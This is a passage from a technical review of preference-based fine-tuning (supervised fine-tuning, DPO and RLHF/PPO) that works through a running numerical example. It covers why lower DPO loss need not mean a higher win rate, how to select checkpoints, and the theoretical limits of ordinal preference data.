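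They also find that as the number of options *K* grows, the result of *t* rounds approaches the RLHF target with β = 1/*t*. In the running example, one round gives a win rate of 0.535 with two options and 0.578 with four, and the win rate approaches 0.686 as the number of options increases. More rounds correspond to a smaller penalty weight β, so a developer who stops early stays closer to the starting model.

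Repetition therefore raises the limit on what fine-tuning can achieve, but it reduces variety because outputs with lower rewards disappear. Ferbach and colleagues show that mixing original data into every round limits how far the model moves from its starting point while still raising its rewards. In the example, if half of each round's training data comes from the starting model, the win rate settles at about 0.568.

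Convergence also depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption. In Condorcet's cycle, the product of the three response probabilities falls in every round unless they are all equal, so probability shifts from one response to another in ever larger swings. The convergence result also assumes that people's preferences stay the same from round to round. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) drops this assumption and finds that where the process can settle changes when preferences shift along with the model.

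### Fine-tuning as an approximate optimiser

Fine-tuning also has a looser connection to win-rate optimisation. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) considers tasks where an answer is simply right or wrong, and shows that fine-tuning on the right answers maximises a lower bound on the chance of answering correctly. The proof uses the inequality *u* ≥ 1 + ln *u*, which holds for every positive *u*. With *u* = model(*y*) / start(*y*), the same steps work for preferences:

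win rate = Σ start(*y*) × *u* × *q*(*y*) ≥ 0.5 + 0.5 × average of ln *u* over the chosen responses.

The right-hand side is the fine-tuning objective, apart from constants. Lowering the fine-tuning loss therefore raises a lower bound on the win rate, but not necessarily the win rate itself.

The guarantee is only useful near the starting model, where *u* is close to 1 and the two sides of the inequality are nearly equal. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that the bound loosens as the model moves away, and describes a variant that tightens it by giving more weight to responses the current model has become more likely to produce. In the running example, the bound for the fine-tuning target is 0.515 and the true win rate is 0.535. For the RLHF target with β at 1, the bound is 0.370 and the true win rate is 0.686. For the model that always produces *a*, the bound is minus infinity.

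The short distance that fine-tuning moves from the starting model limits its win rate more than the direction does. The fine-tuning target has a win rate of 0.5347, and no model that close to the starting model could exceed 0.5349. RLHF with β at about 3.5 moves the same distance and has the same win rate to three decimal places. Fine-tuning is therefore an approximate win-rate optimiser when it takes a single small step from the model that generated the data, or a series of such steps with new comparisons each time. The description doesn't apply when a developer keeps training on old comparisons, or uses the fine-tuning loss to choose between models that are already far from the starting model.

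## Why a lower DPO loss need not mean a higher win rate

DPO has the same target as RLHF when the Bradley–Terry model holds. In the running example with β = 1, that target has a win rate of 0.686. But real training runs stop short of it, so developers have to choose between imperfect models. The DPO loss is an unreliable guide for this choice, because one model can have both a lower loss and a lower win rate than another.

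### The loss and its implicit classifier

For a record in which annotators chose *y* over *y′*, the DPO loss is

loss = −ln σ( β × ln( model(*y*) / start(*y*) ) − β × ln( model(*y′*) / start(*y′*) ) ),

where σ is the logistic function. Training minimises the average over all records. The value of σ(…) acts as a prediction of how likely annotators are to prefer *y* to *y′*, so every language model contains an implicit preference classifier. When β is 1, the predicted odds are simply the ratio for *y* divided by the ratio for *y′*. The RLHF target makes *a* 5.4 times as likely as before and *b* 0.6 times as likely, so its classifier correctly predicts odds of 9 to 1 for *a* over *b*.

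*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) gives a short derivation of the DPO loss. At the RLHF optimum, the reward equals β × ln( target(*y*) / start(*y*) ) + β × ln *Z*. DPO replaces the target in this formula with the model being trained, then substitutes the result into the loss that RLHF uses to fit a reward model. That loss depends only on differences between rewards, so the term with *Z* cancels. This makes the method practical, because computing *Z* would require a sum over every possible response.

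### One target, two objectives

On a fixed set of pairs, the average DPO loss is a constant plus the average KL divergence between the true preference probabilities and those the model implies. If the pairs cover all the responses and the network can represent any distribution, the loss is lowest at the RLHF target. The RLHF objective also measures distance from the target, but it uses the KL divergence over the model's own responses. The two objectives therefore have the same optimum but can rank other models differently.

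The DPO loss and the RLHF objective can disagree by a lot. With β set to 0.1, the model that always produces *a* scores 2.372 on the RLHF objective, the same as the target to three decimal places. But its DPO loss is infinite, because it gives *b* a probability of zero and annotators sometimes chose *b* over *a*.

### What stored pairs leave out

DPO normally trains on response pairs collected beforehand. The loss depends only on how likely the model is to write each of those responses, relative to the reference model, so a model can have a low loss while mostly writing other responses.

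Zhang and Ranganath describe such a case, and the numbers here are added to illustrate it. The starting model produces *j* with probability 0.6 and *k* with probability 0.4, and all the stored pairs come from it. People prefer *j* to *k* with probability 0.8, and prefer either one to a third response, *z*, with probability 0.99. Suppose the trained model produces *j*, *k* and *z* with probabilities 0.06, 0.01 and 0.93. Dividing its probabilities for *j* and *k* by the starting model's gives 0.1 and 0.025. With β = 1, the implicit odds are therefore 4 to 1, which matches people's preference for *j* over *k* exactly, so no model has a lower loss on the stored pairs. But the trained model's win rate against the starting model is only about 0.05. The RLHF target for the same β has the same loss and a win rate of 0.577.

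It makes little difference if the starting model occasionally produces *z*. If it does so with a probability of one in a million, pairs that include *z* would raise the average DPO loss by less than 0.0001, and a dataset of ordinary size would probably contain no such pairs. But the RLHF penalty would be easy to notice, since the KL divergence from the starting model is about 12.6.

Barla and colleagues describe the same weakness in terms of coverage. The known guarantees for DPO require data that cover the responses of every model that training might produce, while those for more cautious methods require coverage only of a good comparison model. Their own method trains several models on separate parts of the data and favours responses to which they all assign high probability, so a response like *z* would need high probability under every model. Their proof applies only to models that store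 each probability in a table, although they also report improvements over DPO on networks with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

Developers often monitor the margin, the difference between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, but it doesn't reveal this problem either, because the margin between *j* and *k* is correct. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) reports a similar failure in practice, across 16 DPO configurations for agents that handle customer service tasks. Some models had a high margin even though they had become less likely to give correct responses. Checking whether the chosen response had become more likely since the start of training was a better way to find the best checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) than using margin or accuracy.

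That signal has limits too. In the running example, the RLHF target raises the probability of *a* by lowering the probabilities of *b* and *c*. The chosen response therefore becomes less likely in about 72% of comparisons between different responses, even though the model is better.

### Fresh samples

One remedy is to collect new pairs as the model changes. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) varies how up to date those pairs are. One copy of the model writes the responses, another copy learns from them, and the developer updates the first copy to match the second every *s* steps. With *s* = 1 the method is fully online, and with larger values the responses come from a slightly outdated model.

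In the example with *z*, fresh samples would reveal the problem. If one response in each pair comes from the current model and the other from the starting model, 93% of the pairs include *z*. The classifier predicts that *z* will win nearly all of those pairs, but *z* loses nearly all of them. If the starting model gives *z* a probability of one in a million, the DPO loss on these fresh pairs would be about 15.

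*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) found a large benefit from fresh samples when training models that predict protein structures. With 100 evaluations of predicted structures, online DPO, which trains on fresh samples, did about as well as offline DPO. With 1,000, online DPO averaged 0.708 for similarity to the correct structure, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget. The comparison used one protein and five random seeds, and its scores don't depend on human taste, so it is only suggestive for chatbots.

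Even with unlimited fresh samples, a lower loss need not mean a higher win rate. Zhang and Ranganath show this with two models in the running example. The *b*-leaning model produces *a*, *b* and *c* with probabilities 0.56, 0.43 and 0.01, and the *c*-leaning model produces them with probabilities 0.60, 0.07 and 0.33. Each is named after the response it produces second most often. With β = 1, their implicit classifiers make the following predictions.

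| Pair | True preference probability | *b*-leaning model's prediction | *c*-leaning model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* over *b* | 0.900 | 0.867 | 0.977 |
| *a* over *c* | 0.931 | 0.996 | 0.879 |
| *b* over *c* | 0.600 | 0.972 | 0.145 |

Both models are badly wrong about *b* and *c*. The *b*-leaning model does predict the right winner, but it gives *b* such a high probability that the 40% of annotators who choose *c* greatly increase its loss. Its average loss on this pair is 1.444, compared with 1.221 for the *c*-leaning model, which predicts the wrong winner.

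The next table compares these models with three others. The fresh-sample loss uses pairs with one response from the model and one from the starting model, while the stored-pair loss uses pairs with both responses from the starting model. Both losses include pairs of identical responses, which always contribute ln 2, or about 0.693.

| Model (probabilities of *a*, *b*, *c*) | Fresh-sample DPO loss | Stored-pair DPO loss | Win rate | KL from the starting model | RLHF objective |
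|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (0.10, 0.50, 0.40) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.463 |
| *b*-leaning (0.56, 0.43, 0.01) | 0.638 | 0.932 | 0.708 | 0.863 | 0.769 |
| *c*-leaning (0.60, 0.07, 0.33) | 0.588 | 0.841 | 0.693 | 0.874 | 0.716 |
| RLHF target (0.54, 0.30, 0.16) | 0.476 | 0.613 | 0.686 | 0.611 | 0.916 |
| *a*-leaning (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | 0.436 | 0.616 | 0.751 | 1.040 | 0.863 |

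The *c*-leaning model has a lower DPO loss on fresh samples than the *b*-leaning model (0.588 compared with 0.638). But it also has a lower win rate, a lower logit win rate (1.127 compared with 1.169) and a slightly higher KL divergence from the starting model. DPO therefore lacks even regularised correspondence, a weaker property that RLHF does have. Regularised correspondence means that any improvement in the objective comes with either a higher *h*-win rate or a smaller KL divergence from the starting model.

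The difference in win rate is only 0.015. One counterexample disproves the general rule but doesn't show how often the rule fails. Zhang and Ranganath also drew thousands of random models in this setup and plotted loss against win rate. The plot contains many other pairs of models that break the rule, and so do similar plots for a starting model that produces the three responses equally often.

A lower DPO loss need not mean a higher win rate because the loss measures how well a model predicts which response people prefer, not which responses it produces. In an *h*-win rate, a comparison in which the model produced *b* and the opponent produced *c* always counts as *h*(0.6). In the DPO loss, the same comparison counts as 1.444 for one model and 1.221 for the other. These values would stay the same if the model had produced *c* and the opponent *b*, because the loss doesn't directly reward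 producing the preferred response.

The stored-pair losses are even more misleading. Both the *b*-leaning and *c*-leaning models have a higher loss than the starting model, although annotators would prefer their responses to the starting model's about 70% of the time. The stored pairs mostly compare *b* with *c*, and both classifiers do worst on that comparison.

The *a*-leaning model has a lower loss on fresh samples than the RLHF target, even though the target's classifier is perfect. Because the *a*-leaning model produces *a* more often, more of its comparisons have a predictable winner. A developer who compares models by online loss is therefore comparing them on sets of pairs that differ in difficulty. Existing online versions of DPO don't train the model to produce easier pairs, because they treat the sampled responses as fixed when calculating each update.

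### Networks that cannot reach the target

The argument so far assumes that the network can represent any distribution, which makes DPO's optimum the same as RLHF's. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) drops this assumption and proves that DPO then finds the closest fit the network allows to the true preferences, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. The model that best fits the preferences may still generate poor responses.

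The paper's example has three responses with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and a starting model that produces each a third of the time. The network has one adjustable parameter, θ. It gives the best response a weight of exp(−θ), the second-best a weight of exp(θ) and the worst a weight of 1, then divides each weight by the total. If nearly all the comparisons in the data are between the second-best response and the worst, DPO chooses θ to fit that pair.

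With β = 1, DPO sets θ close to 1. This correctly predicts how often people prefer the second-best response to the worst, but it lowers the probability of the best response from 0.33 to 0.09. The average reward falls from 1 to about 0.85, and the win rate against the starting model is 0.47. RLHF with the correct rewards moves θ in the opposite direction, to about −1, which gives an average reward of 1.42 and a win rate of 0.59.

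A language model has far more freedom than a network with one parameter, but it also has far more possible responses than parameters, so the assumption fails for real models too. Gopalan and colleagues propose adding variables to the DPO loss that absorb the part of the rewards the network can't express.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that, whether or not Bradley–Terry holds, DPO moves probability towards responses that are more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones, so its result can differ greatly from that of RLHF. This is a fair warning about DPO, but a reward model trained on the same pairs could learn the same distortion, so the contrast is clearest when RLHF uses accurate rewards from another source.

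### Ranking accuracy during training

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* documented the mismatch in 2024, before the theory of correspondence. Zhang and Ranganath are two of its seven authors, so it isn't independent of their later argument. It found that well-known models trained with DPO or RLHF had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common preference datasets. For example, Zephyr 7B scored 42% on one dataset, or 54% after adjusting for response length. Perfect training would have given it at least 86% by either measure.

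The starting model explains much of this gap. Let *c* be the logarithm of how many times more likely the starting model is to produce the rejected response than the chosen one. DPO reverses the ranking only when the loss on that record falls to −ln σ(β*c*) or below. If the starting model is five times as likely to produce the rejected response and β is 1, the loss must fall from its initial 0.693 to 0.182. Long responses can differ in probability by much more. If *c* is 50 and β is 0.1, the loss must fall to 0.007.

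The experiments fit this analysis. When a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained with DPO, its loss fell steadily, but when validation loss was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it originally ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement in loss came from wider margins on pairs it already ranked correctly.

In a separate test, GPT-4 compared the model's responses at different stages of training. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. As the model moved further from its starting point, win rate fell even though ranking accuracy kept rising and the loss on test data kept falling. Ordinary overfitting would have raised the test loss, so it does not explain the drop in win rate. In this training run, a lower loss accompanied a lower win rate, although the run used a small model by current standards, 500 responses per measurement and a language model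 as the judge.

### Selecting checkpoints by win rate

Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate or another measure other than loss. To use win rate, the developer saves copies of the model during training, has each one respond to a set of held-out prompts, and has annotators or a judge model compare those responses with a common opponent's.

*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) tests how well the final validation loss identifies the best combination of β and learning rate (the size of each training update). The researchers trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with many such combinations. They measured regret on a scale from 0, for choosing the best combination, to 1, for choosing the worst. Choosing the combination with the lowest loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on four chat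 benchmarks, in which a judge model assesses the responses, and 0.50 on seven benchmarks of fixed tasks. At the smallest model size, the combination with the lowest loss was the worst one for chat.

Part of the problem is that β appears in the loss, so the same model has a different loss under a different β. Mahadik and colleagues therefore also ranked learning rates separately for each value of β. The correlation between lower loss and better overall performance still ranged from −0.67 to 0.67. Loss did help predict chat quality at most model sizes, with an average correlation as high as 0.50 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but it was too inconsistent to rely on. Each combination of settings had only one training run, so some of the inconsistency may be due to chance.

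For the model with 4 billion parameters, the best combination was about 295 Elo points ahead of the worst, which corresponds to winning 84.5% of comparisons. The worst combinations left the model weaker than it was before DPO.

Measuring win rates takes more work than computing a loss because it requires new responses and labels. Evaluation took 3,395 of the 11,849 GPU-hours in this study, or about 29%, including the fixed tasks, the intermediate checkpoints and a second judge. Developers can save some of this compute by stopping weak runs early, because after about 30% of training, the ranking of combinations on all benchmarks correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, depending on model size.

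Small differences in win rate take many comparisons to detect. Distinguishing the *b*-leaning model from the *c*-leaning model, with win rates of 0.708 and 0.693, would take about 7,300 comparisons for each model just for the expected difference to equal the 95% margin of error. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score also inflates its measured win rate, a risk that *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) raises for fine-tuning as well. If ten checkpoints all have a true win rate of 0.60 and each gets 500 independent comparisons, the highest measured win rate will average about 0.634. A developer who wants an unbiased estimate has to test the selected checkpoint again on new prompts.

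A judge model is cheaper than human annotators, but the resulting win rate reflects the judge's preferences. Mahadik and colleagues repeated their chat evaluations with a second judge. The two judges' rankings correlated at 0.90 or higher for the four larger models, but at −0.27 for the smallest, perhaps because its responses were too similar to tell apart. Judges that agree may also share biases. Mahadik and colleagues advise developers to add human assessment when judges disagree before an important decision, and to check the fixed tasks for losses in ability that a chat comparison might miss.

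## Experiments comparing the three methods

In theory, RLHF has the advantage over DPO and supervised fine-tuning because its objective, apart from the KL penalty, is a form of win rate. But when Zhang and Ranganath trained language models with all three methods, RLHF fell furthest short of its predicted win rate. They attribute this shortfall to optimisation, with the training algorithm stopping well before it reaches the best model for its objective.

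### A simulated annotator

The experiments used Pythia-2.8b, an openly available language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and two public datasets. One was OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written and rated by volunteers. The other was Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness.

Zhang and Ranganath replaced the human labels in both datasets with those of an oracle, a judge model whose preferences they treated as the truth. The same oracle later scored the trained models on 100 test prompts. The experiments therefore can't show how much people would like the models' responses, but using the same oracle for both removes a common source of confusion. When annotators label the training data and a different judge scores the models, a low win rate may only mean that the two disagree.

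For RLHF they varied three things:

- the function *h*, with three options
- the penalty weight β, with four values
- the source of the preference estimates during training, with three options, including a learned reward model and the oracle itself.

All three choices affect which model is optimal. The training algorithm was always proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which was standard for RLHF at the time.

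### Predicted and observed win rates

One can predict the win rate of each method's target without training anything, using only samples from the starting model and the oracle's preferences between them. The prediction is less certain for RLHF and DPO when β is low, because a few sampled responses then receive most of the weight.

On OpenAssistant, the only dataset for which Zhang and Ranganath plot this comparison, supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses matched its prediction. DPO matched its prediction when β was high, a setting that keeps the target close to the starting model. RLHF fell well short of its prediction.

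This pattern makes sense if targets farther from the starting model are harder to reach. In the running example with responses *a*, *b* and *c*, the fine-tuning target has a KL divergence of only 0.030 from the starting model, compared with 0.611 for the RLHF target with β = 1. Fine-tuning reaches its target, but that doesn't make it the better method, because a run that gets halfway to a more ambitious target can still end up with a higher win rate.

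The RLHF models had win rates of 54.6% to 70.5% on the Anthropic data and 58.5% to 66.7% on OpenAssistant. One round of fine-tuning, a much simpler method, has a theoretical maximum of two thirds when the pairs come from the starting model, so the best RLHF run on OpenAssistant only matched that maximum.

Small differences between these runs deserve little weight. With one yes-or-no judgement per prompt, a win rate near 70% on 100 prompts has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. Repeated judgements or graded preferences would reduce it.

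In the Anthropic results, the version of the paper that Zhang and Ranganath posted on 26 July 2025 gives the same win rate, 69.94% (0.99), for three RLHF settings. Separate training runs are unlikely to agree this exactly, so someone may have copied a row by mistake or entered a single run under several settings. Duplicate entries would not change the range of results, since 69.94% is inside it, but they would make comparisons between those three settings worthless.

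### Why the oracle did not help

Runs that trained on the oracle's own preferences did no better than those that used learned estimates, which suggests that errors in the reward model are not the main cause of RLHF's poor results. A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, and the language model can exploit its mistakes. The oracle makes no mistakes by the standard of this experiment because it also does the scoring, so even a response that exploits one of its quirks counts as a real win.

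A calculation with the running example shows how this can happen. Suppose a learned reward model scores *a* at 2.0 instead of the correct 2.603. With β = 0.5, the target's win rate falls from 0.842 to 0.786, so correcting the reward raises the win rate by 0.056 if training reaches the target. But if training always stalls at probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the three responses, where the win rate is 0.668, correcting the reward moves the target further away and may not change the trained model.

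PPO can stall for several reasons. At each step, the language model writes responses and receives a reward for each, while a second network, called the critic, predicts those rewards. PPO then makes a response more likely if its reward was higher than the critic predicted and less likely if it was lower, and it limits the size of each change. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this process brittle because the developer has to coordinate four models: the one being trained, a copy of the starting model, the reward model and the critic. The survey also notes that PPO can be sensitive to its settings and that DPO tends to train more stably. Replacing the reward model with the oracle improves the rewards but leaves the other difficulties in place.

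Even with perfect rewards and a perfect critic, PPO would still learn only from responses that the model happens to write. Suppose that the starting model in the running example produced *a* with probability 0.001 instead of 0.1, and *b* and *c* with probabilities 0.555 and 0.444. With β set to 0.1, the RLHF target would still produce *a* almost every time and have a win rate of 0.913. But there is a 37% chance that *a* never appears in 1,000 samples. A run that never samples *a* can only learn to prefer *b* to *c*, which gives a win rate of about 0.54. Supervised fine-tuning and offline DPO don't depend on what the model happens to sample, because they train on responses already in the dataset.

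### What predicted the win rate

Zhang and Ranganath then looked at which features of an RLHF run were related to its final win rate. Training loss, their measure of how well the optimisation had gone, was a good predictor. A Spearman test, which compares how the runs rank on loss and on win rate, gave *p* = 8.27 × 10⁻⁵. If the two were unrelated, a relationship at least this strong would turn up about once in 12,000 repetitions. The choice of *h*, β and preference estimator had no significant relationship with win rate.

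The second result, that neither β nor the choice of *h* had a visible effect, is more surprising. If the runs had come close to their targets, β should have mattered a great deal, and *h* should have mattered too. In the running example, lowering β from 2 to 0.5 raises the target's win rate from 0.572 to 0.842. With β = 1, the target's win rate is 0.686 for the logit and 0.520 for untransformed probabilities. The result suggests that the runs stopped so far from their targets that the location of the target made little difference.

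The correlation between loss and win rate is less surprising. Because RLHF has regularised correspondence, a run that does better on the objective must have a higher *h*-win rate or have stayed closer to the starting model. The correlation therefore mainly confirms that the runs differed in how well they optimised the objective and that these differences were large enough to show up in the oracle's judgements.

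Both results have statistical weaknesses. A *p*-value depends on the number of runs as well as the strength of the relationship, and it assumes that the runs are independent, an assumption that any duplicated entries would violate. A non-significant result does not show that β, *h* and the estimator have no effect, because with this many settings and only 100 test prompts, the experiment could easily miss an effect of a few percentage points.

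The correlation also can't establish what caused the runs to differ. A direct test would keep the objective, the data and the oracle fixed, change only the optimiser or the amount of training, and check whether the runs that got closer to the target had higher win rates. Best-of-*n* sampling would be a useful benchmark, since it needs no training and best-of-four has a win rate of 80% under ideal conditions. If sampling with the oracle came close to 80% on the Anthropic data, it would show that the starting model could already write much better responses than the RLHF models typically gave.

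### How far the results generalise

Pythia-2.8b is small and was dated by 2025. A larger model with more training before preference tuning produces good responses more often, so reinforcement learning has more of them to reinforce. This could shrink the gap between predicted and observed win rates, although larger models also take more compute to tune.

The use of PPO is a more serious limitation, because the experiments show only that this one algorithm, with the settings Zhang and Ranganath used, failed to reach the optimum. In their lay summary, they claim more broadly that methods that optimise win rate are harder to optimise in general. The Nash learning experiments described earlier are a counterexample to any universal version of this claim, since the RLHF model there nearly always beat its starting model, though that starting model was weak.

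Using an oracle makes it unusually clear whether reward errors are the bottleneck, but it also removes much of what makes reward models fail in practice. Real annotators disagree, make mistakes and see only a few of the responses that a model might write. Even if reward errors weren't the bottleneck for a small model with simulated labels, they could be for a developer with an excellent optimiser and poor data.

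DPO misses its optimum too. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) attributes this to the limited capacity of real networks and to imperfect optimisation, much as Zhang and Ranganath do for RLHF. Unlike them, it concludes that better losses are worth designing even if they all have the same optimum, because the form of the loss affects which model developers get when training stops short of that optimum. Zhang and Ranganath varied *h*, β and the estimator but always trained with PPO, so their results leave open whether a differently shaped objective would be easier to optimise.

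### Later comparisons

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) reports results much more favorable to reinforcement learning. It trained models from the Qwen and Gemma families on Anthropic's dataset and measured how often a judge preferred each one to the original Instruct model, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions. The methods included supervised fine-tuning, DPO and training directly on a reward, which is the closest of these to RLHF. DPO and reward training started from either the Instruct model or the fine-tuned one.

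| Starting point | Its own win rate | After DPO | After direct-reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original Instruct model | 50% (by definition) | 46.9% | 72.4% |
| Qwen, after supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% | 82.0% | 73.8% |
| Gemma, original Instruct model | 50% (by definition) | 47.1% | 68.4% |
| Gemma, after supervised fine-tuning | 50.1% | 54.2% | 75.9% |

Direct-reward training did better than DPO in three of the four matched comparisons. The exception was Qwen after fine-tuning, where DPO led by 82.0% to 73.8%, and the 95% intervals (78.9 to 84.7 and 70.4 to 77.0) don't overlap.

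DPO's 82.0% was only three points above the 79.0% of the fine-tuned model it started from. In all four cases, DPO finished within about four points of where it started. Direct-reward training changed the results more, gaining between 18 and 26 points in three cases and losing about five in the other.

The fourth case could be an optimisation failure of the kind Zhang and Ranganath describe. It could equally be due to a reward that disagreed with the judge, because a model can optimise such a reward perfectly and its win rate can still fall. Win rates alone can't distinguish the two explanations, which is why the oracle was so useful in the earlier experiment.

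The percentages also leave out ties, which were common. Gemma trained with DPO from the Instruct model had 138 wins, 155 losses and 507 ties. Counting each tie as half a win lowers Gemma's direct-reward result from 68.4% to 57.9% when training starts from the Instruct model, and from 75.9% to 66.9% when it starts from the fine-tuned one. DPO's best result falls from 82.0% to 77.1%. The same method still wins each matched comparison. The judge compared each model only with the original Instruct model, so the table doesn't show how often the judge would prefer a direct-reward model to a DPO model.

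The same paper tested its own online method, PARED, which is based on inverse reinforcement learning, a way of inferring a reward from examples of good behaviour. When training started from the fine-tuned models, PARED had the highest win rate of any method for Qwen, at 85.8%, but only 61.8% for Gemma, well below direct-reward training.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, which varied how up to date the training samples were, is closer to a test of whether the objective matters. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, online DPO performed about as well as GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that replaces PPO's critic with the average reward of a group of responses. Both did much better than offline DPO. With fresh samples, the choice between a DPO loss and a reinforcement learning objective made little difference. This fits Zhang and Ranganath's broader view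 that how a developer trains can matter more than the exact objective. But it doesn't fit the idea that reinforcement learning performs worse because it is hard to optimise, since GRPO did about as well as online DPO.

The optimisation explanation still accounts well for the original PPO runs, where the oracle ruled out the main alternative. The later results give much less support to a general rule that methods which optimise win rate do worse in practice. They compare final win rates without measuring how close each run came to its optimum, so the explanation remains largely untested on larger models.

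## Strength of preference and trade-offs between prompts

Suppose one evaluator supplies every label and never makes a mistake or changes their mind. Every preference probability is then 0 or 1, except for ties. Any *h* with finite values ranks models by the share of comparisons they win, so the choice of *h* doesn't matter. But the evaluator may care far more about some of those wins than others.

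Ordinal information gives the order of two options, while cardinal information also gives the size of the difference between them. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. The two choices don't reveal which preference is stronger. Strength matters when every option is better in some cases and worse in others. For example, an AI system may have to choose between an action that usually works well but is occasionally catastrophic and one that is always mediocre.

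### One large improvement against two small ones

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, apply this to the choice between two language models. On one prompt, Model A avoids a dangerous medical error that Model B makes. On two other prompts, Model B has better spelling and style. The evaluator values the medical correction at 100 and each improvement in style at 0.2. If the three prompts are equally common, A is better by

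(100 − 0.2 − 0.2) / 3 = 33.2 per prompt.

However, B wins two of the three comparisons, so its win rate against A is 0.667. If the medical correction were worth only 0.3, B would be the better model, but the evaluator would give the same three labels.

Whitfill and Slocum start from the evaluator's ranking of whole models, which they prefer to interpret as the developer's own ranking. They assume that it satisfies four axioms: the evaluator can compare any two models, the comparisons are transitive, preferences don't jump when response probabilities change slightly, and independence holds. These are essentially the axioms that von Neumann and Morgenstern used for lotteries. The evaluator then ranks models by

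value = Σ model(*y* given *x*) × *r*(*x*, *y*),

where the sum runs over all prompts and responses, and *r* includes how much each prompt matters. Adding a constant to *r* on a single prompt doesn't change the ranking of models, and neither does multiplying *r* by the same positive number on every prompt. Multiplying *r* on one prompt alone can change the ranking, even though it never changes which response to that prompt is better.

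Their impossibility theorem follows from this last fact. Suppose two models differ on only two prompts, and each model is better on one of them. Two evaluators could agree on which response is better for every prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so that one prefers the first model overall and the other prefers the second. Both evaluators would produce the same dataset, however large, so a training algorithm that sees only the dataset must select the same model for both, which is the wrong model for one of them. Therefore, no algorithm that uses only ordinal comparisons can select the best available model for every possible evaluator.

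The theorem depends on the phrase "best available". If training could produce the best response to every prompt, the resulting model would be best however much each prompt mattered, and ordinal labels would be enough. Trade-offs arise because a network has limited capacity and developers keep it close to the starting model. Whitfill and Slocum found evidence of these trade-offs in practice when they tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than at the start. This shows that training helps some examples at the expense of others, although a higher DPO loss doesn't necessarily mean the model's response became worse.

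### How much utility ordinal labels can lose

A developer might accept an occasional wrong choice if it made the results only slightly worse. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, prove that the results can be much worse, even when the algorithm can request unlimited, noiseless comparisons during training.

One analysis treats a trained model as a fixed set of *m* capabilities, called circuits, and a routing system. The routing system converts each prompt into an internal representation, then uses it to choose a capability, possibly at random. Preference training can change the routing but can't add capabilities. The system treats prompts with the same representation the same way, and there are far more prompts than representations or capabilities.

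This resembles an election in which the prompts are voters and the capabilities are candidates. Each prompt ranks the capabilities by how well they answer it. The representations divide the prompts into districts, and each district elects a capability. The conflict between prompts remains even when everyone agrees about every response, whereas in studies such as *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) the voters are people with different preferences.

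The simplest case has three prompts, three capabilities and a single district, so one capability must answer every prompt. The utilities below are one set that fits the conditions in their example. The last column gives each capability's win rate against an opponent that uses all three capabilities equally often.

| Capability | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total utility | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
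| R | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.611 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.389 |
| T | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.500 |

T has the highest total utility, but it is not the best on any prompt. R has the highest win rate, and it also wins under the Borda count, the voting rule that Zhao and colleagues use to represent standard RLHF. If T's utility on the third prompt were 0.1 instead of 0.6, the rankings on all three prompts would be the same, but T's total would be 1.9 and R would be the right choice.

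Voting theorists measure this kind of loss by distortion. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) describes it as the worst-case gap in utility between the best candidate and the one that a voting rule elects, over all utilities that fit the ballots. Zhao and colleagues express the gap as a ratio. They prove that for any starting model and any training algorithm, there are utilities for which

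best attainable utility / utility after training ≥ a constant × √*m*.

This holds even if utilities are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 across the capabilities for each prompt.

A calculation with *m* = 100 and a single district shows how the proof works. Divide the prompts into ten equal groups, each with a different favourite capability. The algorithm sees these rankings and chooses how often to use each capability. At least one of the ten favourites must get a probability of 0.1 or less. Now suppose that the prompts in that group get a utility of 1 from their favourite and almost nothing from any other capability. The remaining prompts get about 0.01 from every capability, with tiny differences that preserve their rankings. The trained model's average utility is at most about

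0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019.

A model that always used the neglected capability would have an average of

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109,

which is 5.7 times as high. With 10,000 capabilities and 100 groups, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 51. With many districts, the proof also has to show that one can choose the groups so that no available routing separates them well.

This is a worst case. In the example, the choice of capability barely matters for nine tenths of the prompts, and the algorithm cannot identify the tenth for which it does. The theorem doesn't show that real prompts are so lopsided, or that typical losses grow with √*m*.

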